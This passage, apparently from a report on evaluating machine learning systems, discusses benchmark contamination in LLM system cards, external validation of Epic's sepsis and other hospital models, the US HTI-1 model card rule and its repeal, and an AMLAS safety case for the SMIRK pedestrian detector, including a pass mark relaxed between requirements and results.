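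Testers can also change the questions that the model receives. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares results on 89 programming tasks with results on altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have memorised the original tasks, or the altered tasks may be harder. The researchers looked for more specific signs of memorisation in how models worked on another benchmark. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that only the hidden tests contained, while its predecessor did so on one. A program made these judgements, and some of the rules may be guessable. For instance, in a task on harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the tests checked, but harmony textbooks also contain such ranges.

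A less demanding way to test whether a model has memorized a question is to hide part of it and have the model fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could fill in missing parts of established benchmarks more often than of newly generated ones. The researchers suspect that patterns in some of their new questions also helped the models guess, so a correct guess does not prove that a model memorized the question.

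Questions with a known date are easy to obtain from mathematics competitions, because somebody else writes them. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) notes that the 2026 US olympiad took place after the end of Claude Opus 4.8's training data, so the model could not have scored 96.7% by having seen the problems. This protection does not last long. The competition was in March 2026, and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, so the same problems may be in that model's training data.

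Keeping a test set private makes it last longer but makes its results harder to reproduce. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and a few sample questions but not the test itself. Privacy also depends on the companies whose models are tested. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to the developers' servers to test commercial models. They kept some problems in reserve in case of a leak and promised to publish everything by June 2025. For public test sets, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find the files and remove them from training data. Neither measure helps with copies that people have already posted elsewhere.

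### System cards in 2026

The largest developers publish system cards, which are longer versions of model cards and can exceed 200 pages. Anthropic's cards differ in how prominently they treat contamination. One released in February 2026 has a section headed "Decontamination" before any results. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview went further. According to the third-party summary *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each of Mythos Preview's repairs on SWE-bench with the original repair and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that Mythos Preview had memorised it. The estimate gave weight to copied comments and identical code, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce.

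Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious repairs. *Section 6*, from the same set of summaries, reports that Mythos Preview kept its lead at every threshold, and that Anthropic left out one benchmark, the image test MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its doubts. Reporting results at several thresholds is much more useful than stating that the developer filtered the data. This method can still miss memorized answers, because a model that remembers which parameter the hidden tests require can write its own code around it that would not look like a copy.

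OpenAI responded to this problem by dropping SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic kept it with an adjustment. By September Anthropic had apparently dropped it too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists SWE-bench Pro among its tests but not SWE-bench Verified. Its table of contents has no section on contamination, though notes on individual tests may cover it. An appendix contains a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The card reports results on that test with web search, so the blocklist presumably stops the model from finding the answers online during the test, which is a different kind of leak from having them in its training data.

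Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should include a record of leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. By comparing the two scores, a buyer could at least see whether a model's lead depends on tasks that may have leaked.

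## Hospital prediction software and the US model card rule

Researchers built most of the chest X-ray classifiers above and published their results. Hospitals also buy predictive models from the companies that supply their electronic health records, and much of what they know about these models comes from the seller. Epic Systems, an American company with 41.3% of the inpatient records market, trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and offers them to all its customers. Its sepsis model did much worse at other hospitals than its documentation suggested. A federal rule has required records companies to document such models since January 2025, but the government has repealed the requirement, effective late December 2026.

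### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

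In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It caught 843 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms, about seven for every case caught.

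Even this overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had often recognised the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Both AUCs can therefore be correct, because they measure how well the model predicts different things, but accurate prediction of billing codes is of little use to a hospital that wants early warning of organ damage.

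The definition of sepsis cannot explain the whole difference. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same first version at four health systems with a single clinical definition, and its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. In a study of nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very ill patients.

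Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the first version's use of antibiotics as an input was another weakness. An antibiotic order is the same kind of cue as a chest drain in an X-ray. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order predicts sepsis well but comes too late for a useful warning.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. They compared the health systems by setting each one's score threshold to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

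| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUCs were consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning, because no site used the model without it.

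A hospital could not safely copy another's settings. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. A higher AUC also did not guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of flagged patients had sepsis there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The AUC excludes some sepsis cases, as the last row of the table shows. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores were unreliable. The test therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

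The results also depend on whether testers evaluate whole encounters or individual scores. The AUCs in the table count each encounter as one case, but a nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When the researchers evaluated every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2–4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate.

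Wong, Currey and colleagues also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no other major differences. The comparison is useful, but it used AUCs and typical scores. It did not include the share of cases missed at the alert threshold, which can differ between groups with equal AUCs. Some groups were also very small. Michigan had 32 sepsis cases among Asian patients, so if the model caught 60% of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 77%.

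The labels also depend on staff suspecting sepsis, because the study counted a patient as having it only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the test doesn't count those missed cases as sepsis. The same problem could affect the X-ray studies that took their labels from doctors' reports.

### Epic's other models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 external studies published up to August 2025 and pooled the results for five models, including the first version of the sepsis model.

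| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled external AUC | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration model performed about as well as Epic reported, so a seller's figures are not always too high. For the sepsis model, results at all 11 sites in the review were below the bottom of Epic's range, which is strong evidence against Epic's figure. Patel and colleagues conclude that the readmission model also underperformed, but the two confidence intervals meet at 0.73, and one of the lowest results comes from patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home.

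The pooled AUC of 0.76 for deaths is also less damaging than it looks. One study had 99% of the patients, all aged 65 or over, and found an AUC of 0.82. The other two covered only cancer patients and found 0.73 and 0.71. Ranking patients by risk is harder when all of them are seriously ill. The pooling method gives studies nearly equal weight when their results differ this much, so the pooled AUC is close to a simple average of the three. All three AUCs were below Epic's 0.89, but the pooled figure doesn't describe any of the groups well.

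Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before use, recording its scores without showing them to staff and comparing them with patients' outcomes. They also advise hospitals to budget for continued monitoring. Their estimates may be too favourable, because researchers may be less likely to publish poor results.

### Documentation compared with reporting guidelines

Four reviewers checked the documentation that Epic gave customers for 12 of its most widely used models, before any federal rule required it. They merged the recommendations of 15 reporting guidelines into 220 items and looked for each one in the documentation. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the applicable items, with a range of 31% to 47%.

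The list combines everything that 15 groups of experts wanted, so a low percentage is unsurprising, and the missing items matter more. At least 90% of the documents gave the definition of the predicted outcome, the AUC, the intended use and the results of internal validation, but half or fewer gave results by age, sex or race, external validation, calibration plots or plans for monitoring.

The sepsis model shows why this pattern is a problem. Its documentation gave an AUC, but customers needed to know how well it would hold up at their own hospital, and for which patients. An outcome definition could have helped a careful reader notice that billing codes were a poor substitute for a diagnosis. Filling in more items in the documentation would not by itself have produced the missing tests.

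### The 31 attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health records software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified products, as the California Department of Justice (2026) notes in a letter opposing the repeal. In January 2024, ONC published its HTI-1 rule, which made documentation of predictive models a condition of certification from the start of 2025.

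ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the text of the rule, says that the agency reviewed 17 sets of reporting recommendations, including the original model card proposal. It favoured items that were common among them and that users could understand. The resulting "source attributes" are facts about a model that the software must make available in plain language. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide for developers, lists all 31 in nine groups.

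| Group | Attributes | Contents | May be marked "not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, what the output represents and its type | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 0 |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid; known risks and limits | 0 |
| Development | 4 | Criteria for including training data; demographic and social inputs; demographic representativeness; relevance of the data to the setting of use | 0 |
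| Fairness process | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | Data source, tester, demographic representativeness and process | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on same-source data; the same on external data; studies of patient outcomes | 3 |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors validity and fairness; results for both on local data | 2 |
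| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the model and corrects its performance | 2 |

The four development attributes cover dataset dependence only indirectly. A hospital can learn from them which kinds of patients the developer included and whether the data suit the intended setting. The list does not expressly include the names of the hospitals that supplied the data or the period the data cover, although a buyer needs both to judge whether a later test is external.

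The rule has separate attributes for external performance, which is an improvement on a card that reports only a same-source test. But developers may mark 11 of the 31 attributes as not available, including all those on external validation and its results. A developer that has never tested its model at another hospital can therefore comply by saying so. That statement is still more informative to a buyer than a blank space, which could also mean that the developer left out a bad result.

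The rule requires developers to report fairness on test data from the same source as the training data, but it does not name a measure of fairness. One developer could report AUCs for each race, and another the share of cases missed for each sex. The rule also sets no minimum number of patients per subgroup and no acceptance criterion for any required test result, such as a largest acceptable gap between subgroups or a lowest acceptable accuracy.

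ONC also did not prescribe a format. Several commenters wanted a standard one, so that the information would be consistent and staff who changed organisations would not have to learn a new layout, but the agency found no consensus on what it should look like. Other commenters objected that the attributes were too prescriptive and would burden developers. ONC replied that similar guidelines had left researchers room to innovate, and that developers would not have to disclose proprietary information.

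The rule covers technology that learns relationships from training data and supports decisions with outputs such as predictions or recommendations, but ONC leaves each developer to determine whether its product fits that definition. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* notes that records companies must supply information about the models they provide themselves, but generally not about third-party tools. For third-party tools, certified software must include a place to record the attributes, but someone other than the records company has to enter them.

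### Certification and local testing

HTI-1 also requires developers to analyse and reduce risks in eight areas, including validity, robustness, fairness and safety, and to publish a summary of what they do. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* examined the public reporting of 35 developers and found it inconsistent and often incomplete, even though all 35 had certification.

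This result is unsurprising given the certification procedure. According to ONC's guide, a developer attests that its product meets the criterion, and the certifying body verifies that the developer has attested. Nobody has to run the model or check its documentation against test data. The study covers the public risk management summaries, so it is only indirect evidence about the 31 attributes customers see inside the software. But the same attestation covers both, so a certificate is weak evidence that either is complete.

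Hospitals therefore have to do their own testing, and many do not. In a 2025 survey study by Nong and colleagues, 61% of the American hospitals that used predictive models said they had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and only 44% said they had evaluated them for bias. An "evaluation" could be anything from a year of running the model without showing clinicians its predictions to a brief look at some scores. Even a willing hospital may be unable to test reliably for bias if it has only a few dozen cases in a subgroup, as the Michigan numbers show.

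California's inquiry into healthcare algorithms, which began in 2022, found similar weaknesses. Many hospitals told the state that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and that they knew little about how vendors had built them. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced or increased bias.

### The repeal

In December 2025, less than a year after the attributes became compulsory, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. One revision would remove the model card requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, still removes those requirements, but it removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

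ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026 and takes effect 60 days later, apart from a few provisions that start on January 1. Its stated aims are to reduce burdens on developers, give them more time for customers' needs and bring more competitors into the market. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the government estimates savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, which does not show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records companies, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards.

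California's letter of February 2026 sets out the four reasons that ONC gave in its proposal and answers each:

- ONC argued that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the attributes. California replied that healthcare providers had told its investigators they needed understandable information from vendors, and that a poorly designed card was a reason to improve it.
- ONC had found no evidence that the attributes had improved hospitals' evaluation or use of AI, or produced the expected savings. California considered this no reason to give up transparency that providers wanted.
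- Records companies complained that other technology companies selling similar products did not face the same requirement. California objected to lowering the standard for everyone to match the least regulated companies.
- ONC expected less regulation to encourage innovation. California answered that trustworthy information helps good products to spread, and that the agency had ignored the burden on hospitals.

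The letter supports the last point by citing another federal rule, against discrimination in healthcare. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. One of the HTI-1 attributes provides this information. After the repeal, hospitals will still have this duty, but the certification programme will no longer require their suppliers to give them the information.

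Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary for hospitals, summarises the reasons in the final rule. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also left the safety of algorithms to the FDA, which regulates medical devices, and to the nondiscrimination rule. But many decision tools in records software fall outside the FDA's review. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the people who actually read the cards were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety.

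### Who used the cards

ONC's evidence that clinicians did not use the cards is weak. The proposal relied on the lack of public evidence that anyone had opened or changed an attribute. Records of who opens a screen normally stay with the hospital or its supplier, so public evidence would be scarce even if people used the cards regularly. The proposal also came within a year of the deadline, before many hospitals would have had reason to choose a new product.

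Low use at the bedside is still plausible. A nurse with a sepsis alert has to decide whether to examine the patient, and a description of the training data would rarely change that decision. ONC explained in HTI-1 that software could show the attributes only to a limited set of users chosen by the hospital, so it did not assume that every clinician would read them. Supporters who commented on the 2023 draft of HTI-1 expected it to help clinicians make judgements about patients and help organisations decide whether to adopt a tool. Evidence about how clinicians use the attributes does not settle whether the attributes help organisations make that decision.

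The claim that committees were the real readers also lacks direct evidence. ONC's statement about the missing evidence covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses, and California's response did not cite any purchase that a card had changed. The state cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Members of such a group are more likely than most to value transparency, and they could value it without using model cards. The use of the coalition's own cards in 36 health systems is better evidence of demand, and it gives some support to the view that hospitals can obtain cards without a federal requirement.

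California's findings about hospitals come from an inquiry that began before HTI-1 existed. They show that hospitals needed information, but not that the 31 attributes met that need. Researchers could investigate whether they did by using access logs and purchasing committee minutes from 2025 and 2026 to look for cases in which a hospital rejected a model, restricted its use or ordered a local test because of something in a card.

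Under HTI-1, a card for the first version of the sepsis model would have had to report performance on same-source data and state whether any external results were available. If it had listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and no external test, a cautious committee would have had a reason to run the model silently first. Only a test on Michigan's patients, however, could have shown that the AUC there would be 0.63.

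Reviewers can find some faults in a model by reading its description. California's letter describes a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using predicted healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to have lower costs than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. An accuracy test against actual costs could have missed this, because the model might have predicted costs well for both groups. HTI-1 requires a description of a model's output. A committee that read "expected cost" there could have questioned the use of cost to measure need before testing anything.

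Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and request them again with every update. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power. Under HTI-1, Epic had to document the new sepsis model once for all its customers. After the repeal, each of the 95 organisations using the model may have to negotiate separately for the same information. A contract that only copies the federal list would have the same main weakness, so it would also need to specify the results the model must achieve on the hospital's own patients.

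## An assurance case for a pedestrian detector

The model cards in American health software gave hospitals facts about a model, but no argument that it was good enough for their patients. Safety engineers instead start with the harm a system could do, set limits on the errors that could cause it, and gather evidence that the system stays within those limits. They present this work in a safety case, an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The University of York has published AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for trained models. A Swedish team applied it to a pedestrian detector and released the whole case, so outsiders can check the figures.

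### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides assurance into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument that links the stage's evidence to a claim, and the six arguments together form the safety case.

| Stage | What the team must produce, besides the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall on the trained model, given the hazards of the whole system |
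| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on the model's performance and robustness, and a check that they preserve the original intent |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the data and a justification of them; three separate datasets; a log of how the team made them; results of checking them |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and results on internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have not seen, and a log of the tests and of how the testers stayed independent |
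| 6. Deployment | Results of tests on the complete system, and a log of the errors to expect from the model |

Stages 1 and 2 turn a concern about harm into a numerical requirement. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of the method, gives the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. Engineers decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They also consider how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop. From these factors they derive the requirement that the model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. The paper lists the factors without showing the calculation, and it describes the choice of precise measures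 as an open question for the method.

In stage 3, the team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. A written requirement for balance would have drawn attention to this before training.

The verification data in stage 5 differ from an ordinary held-out test set because the people who collect them look for realistic cases that could break the model, such as a foggy, icy road with a car approaching on the wrong side. Developers must not see these cases, because they could then fix those examples without fixing the general weakness. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more independent from the developers the testers should be, up to working for a different organisation.

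The 2025 version covers the period after release in more detail. The team records its assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, then monitors whether they still hold. If any stage reveals a problem, the team returns to an earlier one, for example to collect more images taken in bright sunlight.

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. Hawkins and colleagues expect regulators or experts in the field, not AMLAS, to set the acceptable level of risk.

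### From a hazard to a pass mark

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. When the network finds one, an anomaly detector compares the detected figure with the training images and blocks braking if the figure differs too much from them. If the figure passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, SMIRK brakes at full force.

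The permitted conditions are deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright.

A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something harmless, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. The table follows the first hazard through the safety case.

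| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake, with a high risk of death |
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Model requirement | Identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, whatever they look like |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian in the permitted conditions, with fair representation by sex and age |
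| Test subsets | Pedestrians within 50 metres; men, women and children |
| Pass mark | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Result | 3.2% missed |
| Argument | The model meets its limit on data that its developers did not use; a separate company led the tests; the test conditions represent the conditions of use |

The pass mark is the weakest part of this argument. Borg and colleagues took their limits from earlier research, and the related requirement to identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. They confirmed that SMIRK could work with that figure, but they did not base either limit on an agreed acceptable number of deaths or injuries.

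### Results by type of pedestrian

The simulator's catalogue contains eight human figures, and Borg and colleagues ran each one through 616 scenarios. They trained the network on two men and a woman, all in office or casual clothes, and used another man and another woman for internal tests. They kept back a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and a boy for the final verification. This tests dataset dependence much better than a random split of the video frames, because none of these three figures appeared in the training data.

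The table gives the number of images in which the software missed each figure, at all distances up to about 100 metres.

| Figure | Images | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

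Borg and colleagues found that nearly all misses of the boy occurred when he was more than 80 metres away, where a child fills only a few pixels and the requirements no longer apply. Within 50 metres, the complete component missed him in less than 1% of images.

They do not discuss the construction worker, whose misses rose almost fiftyfold when the anomaly detector was on. In the published counts, the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the worker. Each figure appeared in about 29,000 images at that range, so the anomaly detector missed the worker in about 9% of them, which exceeds the 7% limit for passing. The overall rate is only 3.2% because it averages the worker with two figures whom the anomaly detector rarely missed at that range.

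The results table in the safety case labels this subset "males", but sex is an unlikely cause. In the internal tests, the anomaly detector increased misses only from 99 to 109 for a man in business-casual clothes and from 91 to 102 for a woman in casual clothes. The detector is designed to reject unfamiliar input, and it probably rejected the construction worker for looking unlike anyone in the training images. Road workers are also among the pedestrians most likely to be standing in a road. The same problem could affect anyone whose appearance is rare in the training data.

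The anomaly detector reduced the rate of false detections within 80 metres from 0.21% per image, about twice the limit of 0.1%, to 0.015%. But it also made the system miss more pedestrians, and most of the additional misses involved one type of pedestrian.

Another pass mark changed between the requirements and the results. SMIRK's specification requires that the component miss a pedestrian no more than once in 99% of five-image sequences, so at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses. The limit in the results table is 3%. The complete component's result was 2.3%, which meets the table's limit but not the specification's. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met all its requirements.

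### Collisions and the limits of simulation

To test the complete system, Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to 3.1 before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. Braking as effectively as in the first collision would have slowed it to about 12 metres per second, and the safety case does not explain the difference. Both scenarios still passed because the requirement was only to start braking.

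The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios and in four repeats with slightly altered values, and SMIRK braked every time. These eight successes are weak reassurance, because a system that failed in 9% of encounters with him would still succeed in all eight runs nearly half the time. The failure rate per encounter could be lower than the rate per image, because the car gets several chances to detect him, or higher, because SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it.

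There is even less evidence that SMIRK avoids ghost braking. The only objects it had to ignore were plain spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their negative examples, and that they gave every pedestrian the same radar signature. The catalogue has no girls or female road workers, and it allows comparisons only by sex and age. The tests don't show how the network would perform on people with different skin types, people in wheelchairs, or animals such as deer.

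AMLAS requires evidence that a simulator represents the real operating environment. SMIRK meets this requirement almost by definition, because it will only ever operate in the simulator. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Some of them had previously found that nearly identical scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators, so even a claim about simulated roads in general would be unjustified.

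### Average-case testing

The construction worker's result illustrates a criticism that predates SMIRK. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that machine learning researchers test average behaviour when they should look for dangerous failures. Common cases dominate an ordinary score, so a system that is right 99% of the time may have a severe weakness in the remaining 1%. An ordinary score also gives every error the same weight, although mistaking a person for an animal is worse than mistaking a cat for a dog.

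Rostamzadeh and colleagues also apply this criticism to much of the work on distribution shift, because a score on a test set from the hospital or road where the model will operate is still an average. They recommend borrowing from software engineering, where testers write separate cases for situations they expect to cause trouble and rank failures by severity.

AMLAS addresses part of this criticism, because it uses the hazards to determine which errors matter and says the verification data should contain difficult cases. But SMIRK's pass marks are still averages over images, so a miss at 12 metres counts the same as one at 49 metres, although the driver has far less time to correct the closer one. The verification data include 1,031 images of pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view. The complete component missed the pedestrian in 22% of them, but they make up only 0.5% of the data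 and had no separate pass mark. A stricter suite would set separate limits for such cases and weight misses by the speed of the likely impact.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also object that model cards mostly report scores on held-out data and have no standard place for the results of a full set of test cases. They want cards to include those results and an explanation of how the developers chose the cases. They give general recommendations but do not test whether following them makes models safer.

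### From a method to a discipline

A team can produce every document that AMLAS requires and still choose a weak limit or overlook a bad result. Preventing this takes people and institutions outside the team.

People have to agree on the requirements beforehand, ideally including those who bear the risk. The companies that built SMIRK were all represented at the hazard workshop, but road workers were not. If a union representative had attended, the team might have set a separate limit for people in work clothes. Nobody should be able to relax a requirement after seeing the results, or there should at least be a record of who relaxed it and why.

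SMIRK's testing was reasonably independent for a research project. Semcon led the development of the model, and engineers from another company, Infotiv, led the verification. But both companies belonged to the same consortium, and three of the paper's authors, one of them from Semcon, decided together that the system had passed two of its final tests. Borg and colleagues also report that the industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. The project therefore removed most of the information about who had contributed what, which an investigator would need if the system were used in a real car.

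Standards can make such work routine. Carmakers use Automotive SPICE, a framework for assessing how well suppliers develop software, and version 4.0 (2023) added a process for testing trained models. Testers define the test scenarios, how often each one occurs in the test data, the expected results, and the criteria for starting and ending the tests. They keep the test data separate from the training data. They test the trained model, then test it again after it is converted to run on the car's hardware, because the conversion can change its outputs. They trace every result back to a requirement. An assessor rates how capably the supplier carries out this process, but Automotive SPICE does not set the pass marks, so a supplier that allows its detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians could get the same rating as one that allows up to 0.7%.

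Testers also need training, even in basic measures. SMIRK's network draws a box around each pedestrian, and the box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. A box that contains most of a child but is too small therefore counts as a false positive, although braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues spent considerable time making sure everyone on the project understood this.

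*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for outside assessors. The paper distinguishes assurance from auditing as accountants do. An audit mostly examines results after a system's release and looks for violations, whereas assurance starts earlier, also examines how people built the system, and aims to improve it. The prototype consists of a table of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, a rubric for rating both the process and its results, and a template for the final report. An assessor who interviewed SMIRK's testers using these questions might well have asked why a limit had changed from 1% to 3%.

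Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the prototype is usable and finds problems specific to each system. They ran both trials themselves, so it is unclear how well other assessors would do. They also assume that a good process leads to a good system, and acknowledge that proving this would take long studies across many fields.

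Developers have to update the tests in response to reports from real use. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. During deployment, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team reopened its hazard analysis. For SMIRK, even one report of the car failing to brake for a road worker should lead to a new test subset with its own limit, and every later version should have to pass it.

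Finally, someone must have the power to refuse release. Nobody had to make that decision for SMIRK. If the developer decides alone, whoever finds a failed requirement has to persuade colleagues who want to ship the product. American health software had an outside certifier, but it only checked that developers had declared their compliance. A certifier with real power would see the test results and could withhold approval until the product passed.

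### Confirmation bias

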